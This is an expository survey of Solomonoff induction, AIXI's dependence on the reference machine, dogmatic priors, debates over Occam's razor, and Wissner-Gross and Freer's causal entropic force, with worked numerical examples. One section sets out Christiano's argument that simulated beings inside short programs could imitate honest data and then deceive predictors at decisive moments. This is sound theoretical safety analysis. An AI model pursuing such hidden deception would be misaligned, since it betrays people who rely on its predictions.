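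The proof turns weights into code words. A hypothesis with weight 3/8 gets one 2-bit code word and one 3-bit code word, because 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8. The machine reads a code word and then runs the matching hypothesis on the rest of its input. If the input bits are coin tosses, the machine picks that hypothesis with probability 3/8. Almost any set of weights therefore corresponds to some universal machine, provided every hypothesis gets a positive weight and a program can approximate the weights from below.

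Suppose a prior puts 99 per cent of its weight on "010101, then 1s forever" and spreads the remaining 1 per cent over all the hypotheses as an ordinary universal prior would. There is a universal machine for which this is the universal prior. After 010101, the prior assigns a probability of at least 0.99 to the next bit being 1.

Dominance alone is a weaker requirement than being the prior of a universal machine. Every universal machine has programs that print a given number of symbols and then nothing more, so its prior always leaves some chance that the sequence will end. Wood and colleagues constructed a prior that gives each of the two possible first symbols a probability of exactly one half, which leaves no chance that the sequence ends before the first symbol. This prior has dominance, but no universal machine produces it. Since dominance is enough to prove convergence, they asked whether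 the extra properties of Solomonoff's priors have any benefit, but left the question open.

A predictor can recover from a bad prior. If a 0 follows 010101, the favoured hypothesis is ruled out, and all later predictions are those of the ordinary prior, which held the remaining 1 per cent of the weight. The bad prior adds at most about 6.6 bits of loss over the whole sequence. The predictor recovers because it sees the next symbol whatever it predicted, but an agent with a bad prior may never make the observation that would correct it.

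### How a bad machine traps AIXI

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) constructed universal machines that make AIXI behave badly, showing that it can't have an invariance theorem of its own.

One of these machines makes AIXI indifferent between all its possible actions. Suppose AIXI has two buttons and runs for *m* cycles. Every program for this machine starts with *m* extra bits, one for each cycle. A 1 swaps the buttons in that cycle and a 0 leaves them alone. The rest of the program is an ordinary environment that responds to the resulting actions. All patterns of swaps have equal weight, so pressing left and pressing right have the same expected results in every cycle. Any behaviour is then optimal, and what AIXI does depends on how it breaks ties. Leike and Hutter call this machine unnatural because all its programs are longer than *m* bits. The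 same machine also no longer makes AIXI indifferent if AIXI runs for more than *m* cycles.

Their second construction, the dogmatic prior, is more troubling. It can be built for any policy that a program can follow, such as "always press left". Most of the prior's weight goes to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. The rest goes to an ordinary universal prior. If the weights are ten to one and rewards are scaled so that the value of the agent's future lies between 0 and 1, departing from the policy has an expected value of at most 1/11, or about 0.09. AIXI will therefore stick to the policy as long as it expects more than 0.1 from it.

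If the left button always gives a reward of 0.2 and the right button would always give 1, this AIXI can keep pressing left for its entire lifetime. Experience doesn't help, because the normal and the punishing environment produce the same observations as long as AIXI presses left, so the odds between them are still ten to one after a million presses.

This can also happen when AIXI only has to guess the next bit. A policy that gets every third bit right and the others wrong earns a third of the possible reward. If the prior is dogmatic about this policy, AIXI follows it and does worse than random guessing. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI does succeed at such tasks if it maximizes only its next reward, because penalties predicted for the distant future then don't affect its choices.

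The problem affects Bayesian agents in general. AIXI still learns to predict the rewards of its own policy, but it may never learn about actions it doesn't take. But in environments where the agent can always get back to any situation, so that no mistake is permanent, a Bayesian agent that looks further and further ahead eventually acts optimally.

The dogmatic machine is close to ordinary machines by the usual standard, so it is hard to dismiss as another contrivance. With the numbers above, Leike and Hutter calculate that it needs only about four extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs. A translator in the other direction has to describe the policy, but a simple policy such as "always press left" takes few bits to describe. Requiring short translators in both directions would therefore exclude machines that are dogmatic about complicated policies, but not necessarily those that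 are dogmatic about simple ones.

### Rigged scores and an empty kind of optimality

A bad choice of machine can also distort Legg and Hutter's intelligence scores. Suppose AIXI, built on an ordinary machine, starts by pressing left. We can then base the measure on a different machine that gives 99.9 per cent of the weight to an environment where pressing left first leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. AIXI scores less than 0.001, while any agent that starts with a different action scores more than 0.999.

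Conversely, Leike and Hutter proved that for any policy a program can follow, even doing nothing, some universal machine gives it a score as close to the maximum as you like. AIXI is guaranteed the highest score only if it and the measure use the same machine.

Legg and Veness had found in their 2011 tests that small changes to the machine made little difference. That is compatible with this result, because they varied an ordinary programming language without trying to rig it. Their result suggests that people who choose sensible languages may agree about simple agents. But the definition allows any universal machine, so this agreement depends on people choosing sensibly.

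AIXI had another claim to optimality that didn't seem to depend on the choice of machine. Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter showed that every agent has this property. Consider an agent that does nothing, and suppose a rival does at least as well in every environment and better in some. The rival must act differently at some point. There is a simple environment that leads both agents to that point, then gives the maximum reward forever for doing nothing and zero forever for anything else. The rival does worse there, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument works for any agent, so Pareto optimality can't distinguish intelligent agents from others.

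One criterion remains that an agent can meet whatever the reference machine. In every computable environment, the gap between the agent's prospects and the best available to it must shrink to zero on average over time. BayesExp, an agent that Tor Lattimore described in 2013, meets this criterion by adding exploration to Bayesian planning, but it has to try actions that it considers very likely to be harmful or dangerous. An agent can also meet the criterion by falling into a trap, because once it can no longer improve its situation, it is doing as well as possible in it. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI, which Hutter invented, is a "relative theory".

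### The search for a natural machine

The obvious remedy is to use only natural machines. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction*, an earlier defence of the universal prior, argues that reasonable machines have translators of reasonable size. This is plausible for the languages programmers use, but the argument is incomplete without a definition of "reasonable" that doesn't depend on whether a machine makes the predictions we expected.

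In 2010, Markus Müller tried to identify which universal machines are natural. As Leike and Hutter describe it, he imagined universal machines simulating one another, with a simulation being more likely if it needed a shorter translator. If this process settled into a stable long-run pattern, the machines that came up most often could be considered natural, but he found that no stable pattern exists.

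The philosopher Nelson Goodman had raised the same difficulty for ordinary language. He defined something as "grue" if it is green and someone has observed it, or blue and nobody has. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, but an emerald nobody has observed is grue only if it is blue. "Grue" sounds contrived because we define it using "green" and "blue". Someone who grew up with "grue" and a matching word for the opposite case would need an equally contrived definition for "green".

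Choosing the language that has worked best in the past is just more induction, and Ebtekar and colleagues show by counting how little it can establish. Suppose an unknown rule turns each number from 0 to 18 into another number in that range, and we observe that 4 gives 4, 8 gives 8 and 11 gives 11. The rule "leave the number alone" turns 0 into 0. But the rule

x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11),

taking the remainder after division by 19, fits the same three observations and turns 0 into 9. About 288 quintillion rules fit, and equal numbers of them give each possible answer for 0.

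The same count applies when each observation is a whole problem. Even if simple rules solved the last hundred problems, every possible rule for the next one is still consistent with that record. The argument also applies to evolution. If creatures were born with every possible rule in equal numbers, and only those that answered correctly survived each day, the survivors of the first three days would do no better than chance on a new question on the fourth. Learning from experience works only if the starting population or prior already favours some rules.

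The theory of universal prediction treats all universal machines alike, so any argument for a particular machine has to come from outside the theory. Sterkenburg thinks such an argument would look much like an argument for a particular inductive bias. We would then do better to study that bias directly and ask what kinds of data it suits.

### Does the theory justify Occam's razor?

Supporters have claimed that Solomonoff induction does more than predict accurately. In 2011, Samuel Rathmanner and Hutter published a long philosophical defence of it, which Ebtekar and colleagues describe as advocating it as a "gold standard" for induction. Part of its appeal is that it seems to explain why we should prefer simple theories. A universal prior gives more weight to data with short descriptions, and its predictions converge to the truth in any computable world, so preferring simplicity seems to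 lead to the truth.

Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, argues that this reasoning has "no such justificatory force". He restates it in Bayesian terms and finds that the supposed preference for simplicity is an assumption of effectiveness, roughly that a program can capture the patterns in the data. The convergence theorem then shows that a method that assumes computable patterns will succeed if the patterns are computable. This result is useful, but it is close to circular as an argument for simplicity, because it gives no independent reason to expect simple patterns.

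His later work traces the problem to the convergence proof, which relies on dominance. Dominance requires only that every hypothesis has a positive weight, so a prior can put 99 per cent of its weight on an absurdly complicated hypothesis and still have it. Simple hypotheses get smaller error bounds on an ordinary machine only because we gave them larger weights, and other hypotheses would get the smaller bounds if we had given the larger weights to them.

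Sterkenburg adds that we can define the same set of priors without weighting programs by length. Suppose we choose the machine's input bits with a coin that lands on 1 nine times in ten. The ten-bit program 1111111111 then has a probability of about 0.35, while the three-bit program 000 has a probability of 0.001, so a shorter program is no longer always more probable. Yet the resulting prior is also the one that some other universal machine produces with a fair coin.

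Any prior over infinitely many hypotheses has to favour some of them, since at most a thousand can have a weight of 1/1,000 or more. A defender could answer with this fact, but it doesn't determine which hypotheses a prior should favour. As Ebtekar and colleagues observe, we can turn any prior into a preference for simplicity by inventing a code that gives the most likely hypotheses the shortest names.

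The remaining assumption, computability, is very broad, and physicists have never had to give up a theory because it was computable. But Sterkenburg points out that calling the universal prior free of assumptions commits us to the view that we will only ever meet computable processes. One basis for this view would be the physical Church–Turing thesis, the claim that a computer could in principle simulate every physical process, though he considers the thesis hard to evaluate. We can't settle it with a finite record either, because for any such record there is a program that prints it.

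### Neth's dilemma

Sven Neth argued in 2023 that two defenses of Solomonoff induction are incompatible. Defenders usually answer the charge that the reference machine is arbitrary by pointing out that different universal priors converge as data accumulates. They answer the charge that nobody can compute a universal prior by saying that we can approximate one. But as Sterkenburg explains, two approximations need not converge, so defenders who rely on approximation can't also appeal to convergence.

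Two predictors are sure to converge only if they treat the same outcomes as possible. All universal priors give a positive probability to every computable sequence. But by Putnam's argument, any computable predictor gives zero probability to some computable sequence, and different predictors can rule out different ones. Suppose Anna and Ben use different approximations, and Anna's rules out a sequence that Ben's allows. If that sequence occurs, Ben may learn to predict it, but Anna never will. People with different priors can even move further apart as they see more of the same data.

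Anyone who defends Solomonoff induction by its convergence is therefore defending a predictor that nobody can use. If they rely on approximations instead, they have to justify their choice of machine and approximation method, because more data may not remove the effects of either choice.

Neth doubts that a defender's real beliefs could follow the universal prior while the approximation just reports them, because a brain or a computer can presumably only represent and act on computable beliefs. A defender could instead require all approximations to rule out the same sequences. This restores convergence, but it adds an assumption about the world beyond computability, and the universal prior was supposed to make such assumptions unnecessary.

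This drawback may be acceptable in practice. If two approximations give positive weight to every program that runs within a certain time limit, both will learn any sequence that such a program generates, whatever languages they started from. They can disagree forever only about sequences that take longer to compute. But accepting the drawback means giving up the claim to universality, and it doesn't settle which approximation to trust after six symbols.

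### Reasoners inside short programs

In 2016 Paul Christiano raised a stranger objection, about what some short programs would compute. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* lays out the argument. A short program can simulate an entire universe, because simple laws can have complex results. In Conway's Game of Life, for example, a few fixed rules for switching the cells of a grid on and off produce very complicated patterns. Some simulated universes may contain intelligent beings with goals, who might work out that people elsewhere base important decisions on the universal prior. They would then have a reason to make their universe output data that matches what those people have seen so far, and to change that output when a wrong prediction would serve their goals.

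An honest program for our data may not be much shorter than the rival program, because the laws of physics don't single out the data from a camera. It has to specify the laws of our universe, where the camera is, and how to turn the camera's signals into bits. The rival program specifies some simple laws and a place to read the output. Its inhabitants, however, don't know which camera we are using, so they have to divide their efforts among many possible targets.

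The outcome depends on how many bits each part takes. Suppose, using invented figures, that the honest program needs 300 bits for the laws and 200 to find the camera. The rival needs 300 bits for its laws, 50 for a place that its inhabitants can control, and the equivalent of 100 more because the inhabitants have to cover 2¹⁰⁰ targets. The rival is then effectively 50 bits shorter and has about 10¹⁵ times the weight. If there are 2²⁰⁰ targets, it is effectively 50 bits longer, and the honest program outweighs it by the same factor.

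Critics deny that deceptive programs make up most of the prior. If there is a simple way to pick out important data, an ordinary program could use it too, without simulating a civilisation. Supporters answer that "data that matters to people who use the universal prior" is very hard to specify directly, whereas intelligent beings could work it out. The beings could also copy any simple method, including choosing targets at random, so they should do at least as well as a program that uses that method. Another difficulty is that the beings can't compute the universal prior, so they would have to predict the behaviour of people who use an approximation. That approximation might contain simulated beings who use a cruder one, and so on, and it isn't clear that this series converges.

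The convergence theorem limits the damage, since a program that makes a false prediction loses influence. But if the honest program is 500 bits long, the theorem still allows nearly 700 predictions whose probabilities are off by 0.5, and one at the right moment would be enough for a deceiver. Both sides accept that the answer depends on the constants, but nobody knows their values, which also vary with the reference machine. On a machine with our physics and the camera's location built in, the honest program would be very short and the objection would be much weaker.

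### Averaging over machines

In *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, Young (2026) gives each universal machine a weight and averages their universal priors, so no single machine has to be chosen. His main aim is to model how language models are trained. A language model learns from many separate documents, but Solomonoff's rule works on one long string. Joining the documents could introduce misleading patterns, such as alphabetical order.

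Young's scheme multiplies each machine's weight by the probability it gave to each sequence in the training data. For example, we can give equal weights to the two machines for 010101, the original (A) and the other (B), and ignore all but the three programs on each. After 010101, their average gives a 0 a probability of about 0.23. If the training data contains 0101010 three times, each example multiplies the odds in favour of A by 6.6, because A gives this sequence a probability of 33/1,024 and B gives it 5/1,024. The odds are then about 287 to one, and the probability of a 0 after 010101 in a new sequence rises to about 0.93.

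Young also proved an upper limit on the total excess error on a dataset, which is the error beyond what someone who knew the true source would make. The limit depends on how complex the source is under the starting weights, so the average excess error per sequence goes to zero as the dataset grows.

This account explains well how data can correct a poor choice of language, but it replaces the arbitrary choice of machine with an arbitrary choice of starting weights. Extending the proof by Wood and colleagues, Young showed that an average over all universal machines is itself the universal prior of some single machine, and that every universal prior is such an average. Someone who puts nearly all the starting weight on machine B is in almost the same position as someone who chose B.

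### Measuring length from what we already know

McGregor had complained that the theory takes a "God's-eye view" and ignores information in the structure of the observer. Ebtekar and colleagues respond by giving up the search for absolute simplicity and including that information in the definition. A program counts as short if it is short for someone who can look up everything they already know. Ebtekar and colleagues call this knowledge the observer's information vantage point.

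Their example is the text of *Hamlet*. The full text is long, but a compressed file is shorter, if you have the software to open it. With an internet connection, a one-line command will fetch the text, and for someone who knows the play by heart, the words "Text of Hamlet" are enough. The length that matters is that of the shortest instruction that gets you the text. Next year's sports results have no such short instruction, because nobody has them yet.

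Storing more data doesn't always help shorten a program. Jorge Luis Borges imagined a library containing every possible 410-page book. The library would include *Hamlet*, but directions for finding it would be about as long as the play.

Formally, they attach a tape *q* to the reference machine. It holds all the available information, and a program can read any part of it. M^q is the universal prior for this machine. Its total loss L on a sequence *x* is again −log₂ M^q(x). Let μ_p be any other predictor, with its program and data written on a tape *p*. The regret theorem is

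L(M^q, x) − L(μ_p, x) ≤ MI^q(p : x) + c

The left-hand side is the regret, or how much worse M^q does than the rival. MI^q(p : x) is the information about *x* that *p* contains and *q* does not, measured as the number of bits by which adding *p* to the tape would reduce M^q's loss on *x*. The constant *c* depends only on the reference machine.

In the proof, a universal machine that holds *p* can run the rival predictor, so M^p does at least as well as μ_p, up to a constant. The next step is to compare M^p with M^q, which holds *q* instead. M^q's loss minus M^p's loss equals what *p* would add to *q* minus what *q* would add to *p*. The second quantity can only help M^q, so dropping it gives the theorem.

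For example, let *x* record the winners of 300 evenly matched games. M^q loses about one bit per game, or 300 in total, while a rival with the results already stored in its program loses nothing. The theorem allows this regret of 300 bits because the rival's program contains 300 bits about the games that aren't in *q*. If a rival instead uses a long list of random numbers unrelated to the games, the list doesn't raise the bound. This improves on an older bound, which grew with the length of the rival's program whether or not its contents were relevant.

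Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that no short program can create information about *x* from nothing, even if it uses random numbers. A program can therefore beat M^q by much only if it has relevant information that M^q lacks. They suggest that practical AI systems could aim for a similar bound against rivals that use much less computing power.

This is the most convincing defence against the charge of arbitrariness, because it explains why a programmer today and one in 1960 should consider different programs short. But it requires large concessions. There is no longer one ideal predictor, since people with different information have different ones. The theorem also doesn't guarantee accurate predictions, only that no available method would have done much better.

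The constant also remains. It is the same for every rival and every sequence, and the paper notes that we can choose the reference machine to keep it small, but we still have to choose a machine. Ebtekar and colleagues reply that any more suitable language we have is already on the tape, where a short pointer will reach it. But the tape may also hold unsuitable languages, and the pointer lengths then determine how much influence each language has. A difference of a few bits matters little over a long sequence, but it was enough to change the answer for 010101.

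The theorem also compares predictors on the same sequence, but an agent's actions help determine which sequence it sees. The AIXI that always presses left can predict its 0.2 rewards almost perfectly, with very little regret, and never find out that the other button gives a reward of 1.

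## 2013: Wissner-Gross and Freer's force toward open futures

An AIXI with a dogmatic prior keeps pressing the left button because, under that prior, any other action is likely to forfeit all its future reward. In Wissner-Gross and Freer's theory, a system moves toward states from which many different futures are possible, whatever those futures contain. The theory uses no rewards and no prior over programs.

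Wissner-Gross and Freer outlined the idea in a conference abstract, *A Thermodynamic Model for Behavioral Intelligence*, and published the full version in *Physical Review Letters* in April 2013. Wissner-Gross, a physicist, told Inside Science that the paper was "basically an attempt to describe intelligence as a fundamentally thermodynamic process". The paper begins by listing earlier work, in fields from cosmology to computer science, that seemed to connect intelligence with entropy.

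### Entropic forces and entropy production

Wissner-Gross and Freer start from F = T∇S, an equation from the physics of entropic forces, such as the pull of a stretched rubber band. They take it from Verlinde's *On the Origin of Gravity and the Laws of Newton* (2010), which argues that gravity is an entropic force. They need only his standard account of entropic forces, which doesn't depend on his claim about gravity.

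The size of such a force can be calculated for a chain of four links, fixed at its left end, in which each link points left or right. Only one arrangement stretches the chain fully to the right, but four put its free end two link lengths to the right of the fixed end. The chain's entropy therefore rises by *k* ln 4 when it shrinks from the first position to the second. If each link is a nanometre long and the chain is at room temperature, the average pull over that distance is about three trillionths of a newton.

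This force needs only a heat bath, meaning surroundings at a steady temperature whose molecules constantly jostle the chain. No special field carries it. Verlinde also shows that if the chain slowly lifts a load as it contracts, the heat bath supplies the energy and loses as much entropy as the chain gains.

The tendency toward higher entropy gives a direction of change but not a speed. Some physicists therefore propose a stronger principle, maximum entropy production. In one common version, a system kept out of equilibrium, such as an atmosphere heated by the sun, settles into the state that produces entropy fastest within its constraints. Han, Kataman-Kustwan and Bezryadin (2026), in *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production*, cite Paltridge's calculations, which used this idea to estimate the temperatures of the Earth's atmosphere roughly correctly. They support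 a version of the principle but acknowledge that physicists still debate it heavily and do not generally accept it.

One difficulty is deciding which system's entropy production to maximise. Han and colleagues put silver particles in alcohol and connected the mixture to a voltage source through a fixed resistor. The particles link up into conducting chains, which lowers the mixture's resistance. The heat produced in the mixture peaks when its resistance equals the resistor's, but the whole circuit then produces only half its maximum heat. The circuit's total keeps rising if the mixture's resistance falls further. "Maximise entropy production" therefore predicts different end points depending on whether it is applied to the mixture or the whole circuit.

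When Han and colleagues connected two samples side by side, usually only one formed a good conducting path, and the circuit's total approached its calculated maximum. They take this as support for the principle, but their explanation also involves ordinary electricity, because the first path to form lowers the voltage across the other sample.

The theoretical case is also uncertain. In *Information theory explanation of the fluctuation theorem* (2003), Dewar derived maximum entropy production from a general method for reasoning with incomplete information. In *Maximum Entropy Production as an Inference Algorithm* (2009), Dewar tentatively suggested that the principle is a method of inference that turns physical assumptions into predictions, rather than a law of physics. *Comment on an information theoretic approach* (2010) argues that the 2003 derivation has a fundamental flaw.

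Wissner-Gross and Freer mention a system's "bias towards maximum instantaneous entropy production" without discussing this dispute. They use the principle as inspiration rather than as a step in a proof, so their formula doesn't strictly depend on it. But because the principle is disputed, they were generalising a conjecture, not an established law.

### Universes and games of Go

The word "causal" in their title echoes a proposal in cosmology. Empty space seems to have a small energy, called the cosmological constant, which speeds up the expansion of the universe. It is at least 55 orders of magnitude smaller than expected from particle physics. One explanation is that the constant varies between widely separated regions of the universe, and that observers can exist only where it is small. But galaxies could form even if this energy density were about 5,000 times the present density of matter,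 and it is actually only about 2.3 times that density. So if observers need only galaxies, the observed value is still surprisingly small.

In *Predicting the Cosmological Constant from the Causal Entropic Principle*, Bousso, Harnik and colleagues estimated the number of observations in a possible universe from its entropy production, instead of requiring galaxies. Observing anything uses free energy and so produces entropy. They counted the entropy that matter produces in a causally connected region, the largest region that anyone could probe. The observed cosmological constant then falls comfortably within the likely range. Wissner-Gross told Gizmodo that he found these results "very suggestive" of a deeper relationship between entropy production and intelligence.

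This work links entropy to observers only loosely. Bousso and colleagues calculated that most of the entropy comes from interstellar dust warmed by stars. Entropy is a rough indicator of where observers might live, and the observers themselves contribute very little of it. The principle also adds up entropy over a region's whole history, which makes it closer than the moment-by-moment principle to what Wissner-Gross and Freer later did.

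Their example from computer science was Go, where programs had begun to beat strong human players. Wissner-Gross and Freer attributed this to "maximizing accessible future game states". The article they cite, *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* (Gelly, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2012), describes a different method. The programs play out many partly random games from the current position and score each move by its average result. A move that leads to six wins in seven simulated games scores 6/7, while one that leaves thousands of continuations open but loses in all of them scores zero.

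Go programs that use random play bear some resemblance to Wissner-Gross and Freer's proposal. Gelly and colleagues note that random play favours positions with "many available winning strategies", which is useful against opponents who make mistakes. But these programs count ways of winning, which they can do only because the rules of Go define a win. Wissner-Gross and Freer wanted to do without a defined win.

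### From present arrangements to future paths

In an ordinary entropic force, a microstate is an arrangement of the system at one moment. Wissner-Gross and Freer instead treat an entire path as a microstate, where a path records the positions and momenta of all the system's parts from now until a time τ later. They group the paths by starting point, so all the paths that begin in the same present state belong to one macrostate. Causal path entropy is the entropy of that group:

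S_c(X, τ) = −k_B ∫ Pr(x(t) | x(0)) ln Pr(x(t) | x(0)) Dx(t)

Here X is the macrostate, x(0) is the present state that defines it, and x(t) is a path that starts there. Pr(x(t) | x(0)) is the probability that the system follows that path, given its present state. The integral with Dx(t) sums over all possible paths, and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. This is the formula −*k* Σ *p* ln *p* again, with *p* now the probability of a path.

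Things outside the system, such as air molecules, also affect which path it takes. Wissner-Gross and Freer get the probability of a path by adding up all the ways the surroundings could behave while the system follows it.

The causal entropic force is then

F(X₀, τ) = T_c ∇S_c(X, τ), evaluated at X₀

X₀ is the present macrostate, and ∇ gives the direction in which changing the starting state raises the entropy fastest. The "causal path temperature" T_c sets the strength of the force. It is also needed to make the units work, since entropy times temperature is energy, and energy divided by distance is force.

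Dewar had already defined an entropy over paths, which he could group by features other than their starting state, such as an average over time. Wissner-Gross and Freer group paths only by starting state, because a system can respond to a difference between its present state and a neighbouring one but can't respond directly to an average over a period that hasn't happened yet. They note that forces derived from Dewar's more general quantity usually only describe a system's large-scale behaviour, and they present their own force as one that could act directly on the system's parts.

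### A walker on five cells

For example, suppose a walker starts on one of five cells in a row, numbered 1 to 5. At each step it tosses a coin to decide whether to move one cell left or right, except in cells 1 and 5, where it can only step inward and doesn't toss.

Over two steps, a walker that starts in cell 3 can follow four paths: 3–2–1, 3–2–3, 3–4–3 and 3–4–5. Each has probability 1/4, so the path entropy is 2 bits. From cell 2, the path 2–1–2 has probability 1/2, because the step back from cell 1 is certain, and the paths 2–3–2 and 2–3–4 each have probability 1/4. Their entropy is 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 2 = 1.5 bits. From cell 1, the walker must go to cell 2 and then moves to cell 1 or cell 3 with equal probability, so the entropy is 1 bit. By symmetry, the entropy is 1.5 bits from cell 4 and 1 bit from cell 5.

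The path entropies from cells 1 to 5 are therefore 1, 1.5, 2, 1.5 and 1 bits. They rise by half a bit per cell toward the middle, so the force pushes the walker toward cell 3 from either side and is zero there.

There is a quicker way to get these numbers. Each step from an inner cell adds one bit and each step from an end cell adds none, so the path entropy is the number of steps minus the expected number of steps taken from an end cell. This makes it easy to try other horizons:

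| Steps ahead | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 3 | 2.5 |

With one or three steps, cells 2, 3 and 4 tie, so the middle is no longer the single best cell. This alternation is an artifact of requiring the walker to move at every step, but it shows that the horizon can change the force's direction as well as its strength.

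The example also shows that "keeping futures open" here means keeping a variety of routes rather than destinations, since path entropy measures the variety of routes. From cell 3 the walker can end up in cell 1, 3 or 5 after two steps, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The entropy of the destination is 1.5 bits, which is less than the path entropy of 2 bits because two of the routes end in the same cell. The destination entropy is 1 bit from cell 1 and about 0.81 bits from cell 2, so a force based on destinations would push a walker in cell 1 away from cell 2, even though it has to go through cell 2 to reach the middle.

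All the differences in path entropy come from the end cells, where there is no coin toss. Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, objected that the paper's simulations have no equivalent of these cells, because their noise is the same everywhere.

### Deriving the paper's formula for the force

The definition compares the entropy of the present state with that of its neighbours. Wissner-Gross and Freer convert it into a formula that uses only paths starting from the present state. They assume that a heat bath at temperature T_r acts on the parts of the system that will feel the force. After every short interval ε, the bath gives each of these parts a new random push, which stays constant until the next one. Friction removes the part's old momentum over the same interval. The system's internal forces, such as gravity acting on a pole, still apply.

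For one such part, labelled *j*, with initial position q_j(0), the definition gives

F_j = T_c ∂S_c / ∂q_j(0)

In other words, the force is T_c times the rate at which path entropy changes when we shift the part's starting position.

Each path contributes −Pr ln Pr to the entropy, and shifting the start changes both Pr and ln Pr. Added up over all paths, the changes in ln Pr contribute only the change in the total probability. That is zero as long as the probabilities of all the paths always add up to one. The paper gives paths that leave the allowed region a probability of zero, so the paths that remain must make up the full total. This leaves

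F_j = −k_B T_c ∫ [∂Pr / ∂q_j(0)] ln Pr Dx(t)

The next task is to find how a path's probability changes with its starting position. The heat bath's pushes are independent, so a path's probability is the product of the probabilities of its short steps. Only the first step's probability depends directly on where the path starts, so only the first interval, of length ε, needs to be considered.

During that interval, the random push f_j(0) moves the part a little to one side of where it would otherwise have gone. The possible landing places form a bell curve. If we shift the starting position slightly to the right, the whole curve shifts to the right with it. Landing places to the right of the average become more likely and those to the left become less likely. For a bell curve, the rate of change is the probability itself multiplied by the distance from the average and divided by the variance.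 The distance is f_j(0)ε²/2m_j, where m_j is the part's mass, and the variance is k_B T_r ε²/4m_j. The mass and the interval cancel, leaving

∂Pr / ∂q_j(0) = [2f_j(0) / k_B T_r] Pr

This holds only if ε is so short that the internal forces barely change during the interval. Substituting it into the previous equation gives the paper's main result, its equation 11:

F_j(X₀, τ) = −(2T_c / T_r) ∫ f_j(0) Pr(x(t) | x(0)) ln Pr(x(t) | x(0)) Dx(t)

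Every possible future begins with a random push in some direction. The formula adds up these first pushes, weighting each by −Pr ln Pr, where Pr is the probability of the path that follows. If pushes to the right lead to many different paths and pushes to the left lead to a few predictable ones, the rightward pushes get more total weight and the force points right. The ratio T_c/T_r sets the strength of the force relative to the heat bath.

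The walker in cell 2 can illustrate this, although it moves in jumps. A first step to the left counts as −1 and one to the right as +1. The only path that starts to the left has probability 1/2 and weight 1/2 × 1 = 0.5. The two paths that start to the right each have weight 1/4 × 2 = 0.5, for a total of 1. The signed weights add up to 1 − 0.5 = +0.5, so the force points right, toward the middle. In cell 3, each side has a total weight of 1, so the two cancel.

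In this form, an agent could estimate the force by imagining many random futures and comparing those that start in different directions. This resembles how Go programs use random games, except that the weights depend on how varied the futures are, not on who wins.

The imagined futures are also random in that the causal entropic force doesn't act in them. AIXI plans assuming it will keep choosing the best action, but the force on this system depends on what would happen if the heat bath pushed it around from now until τ. Suppose a narrow bridge with no railings crosses a river to a large open field. An agent that could walk straight would cross safely, but most random walks would end in the river. If falling in leaves few further paths, the force may push the agent away from the bridge.

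### When the force vanishes and when it matters

Wissner-Gross and Freer name three cases in which the force vanishes, one of which is a system whose dynamics are the same at every position. If the five cells formed a ring, the walker would toss a coin at every step and every cell would have a path entropy of 2 bits, so there would be no force in either direction. Wissner-Gross and Freer therefore confine their simulated systems to a bounded region.

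The force also vanishes as the time horizon shrinks to zero, since a walker that takes no steps has only one possible path, wherever it stands. Finally, it vanishes if the system and its surroundings are entirely deterministic. If a fixed rule determined every step, each starting cell would lead to a single certain path, so the path entropy would be zero everywhere. The force therefore requires some uncertainty about the future, which the heat bath provides in the paper.

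Even a nonzero force can be too weak, or have too short a time horizon τ, to produce non-trivial behaviour. Wissner-Gross and Freer report that such behaviour appeared in all four of their simulated systems under two conditions. The energy k_B T_c had to be larger than the typical energy of the system's own motion, and τ had to be longer than the typical time that motion takes. For a pole hanging from a cart, these are the energy needed to lift the pole upright and the time it would take to swing through a semicircle under gravity.

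Suppose the pole is light and one metre long, with a one-kilogram weight at its end. Released from the horizontal, it swings through a semicircle in a little over a second, so τ has to be longer than that. Lifting the weight from the bottom to the top takes about 20 joules. For k_B T_c to exceed 20 joules, T_c has to be more than 10²⁴ kelvins, about 10¹⁷ times the temperature at the centre of the sun. Wissner-Gross and Freer describe T_c as the strength of the system's bias toward high path entropy, so it isn't a temperature that a thermometer could measure. They also suggest reading it as the rate at which paths turn into one another in an imaginary collection of all possible paths, much as a chain molecule changes shape.

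### A force that the second law doesn't supply

According to the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated system tends to increase. *Gravity as a thermodynamic phenomenon* (2017) calls the pull of a stretched chain molecule "a direct consequence" of that law. The molecule and a heat bath are enough to produce the pull, without any added force.

The causal entropic force doesn't follow from the second law. Under the second law, molecules in a box of gas spread evenly through the available space, including near the walls, whereas a particle under the causal entropic force moves toward the centre. The science writer Philip Ball (2013), who found the work interesting, pointed out that there is no real reason why this force should control the particles and that the researchers "just imposed that property". Physics Today's *Simulated entropic force shows behavior analogous to intelligence*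 (2013) also describes causal path entropy as related to ordinary entropy but distinct from it.

Path entropy also differs from entropy production, although Wissner-Gross and Freer introduce their idea as maximising entropy production between now and a future time, instead of greedily at each instant. Their formula measures how uncertain the path is, not how much heat the system gives off along the way. The five-cell example gives path entropies without reference to heat. Unlike Verlinde's account of the chain, their equations also don't track where the energy for the force comes from.

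The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected in the *New Yorker* that the physics was made up. Ball replied in *Stuck in the middle again* (2013) that physicists have long learned from asking what would happen if a system obeyed a different rule. He added that Wissner-Gross and Freer's rule was well motivated, since physicists already use quantum theory to calculate how light travels by adding up all its possible paths.

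That is a good defence of publishing the paper, but it doesn't make an invented rule explain real behaviour. A bowl of the right shape would push a marble toward its centre much as the force pushes a particle toward the centre of a box, and nobody would say that the marble wants to keep its options open. For the force to explain what a crow does, something in the crow has to work out which actions lead to more varied futures, or evolution has to have given it responses with the same effect.

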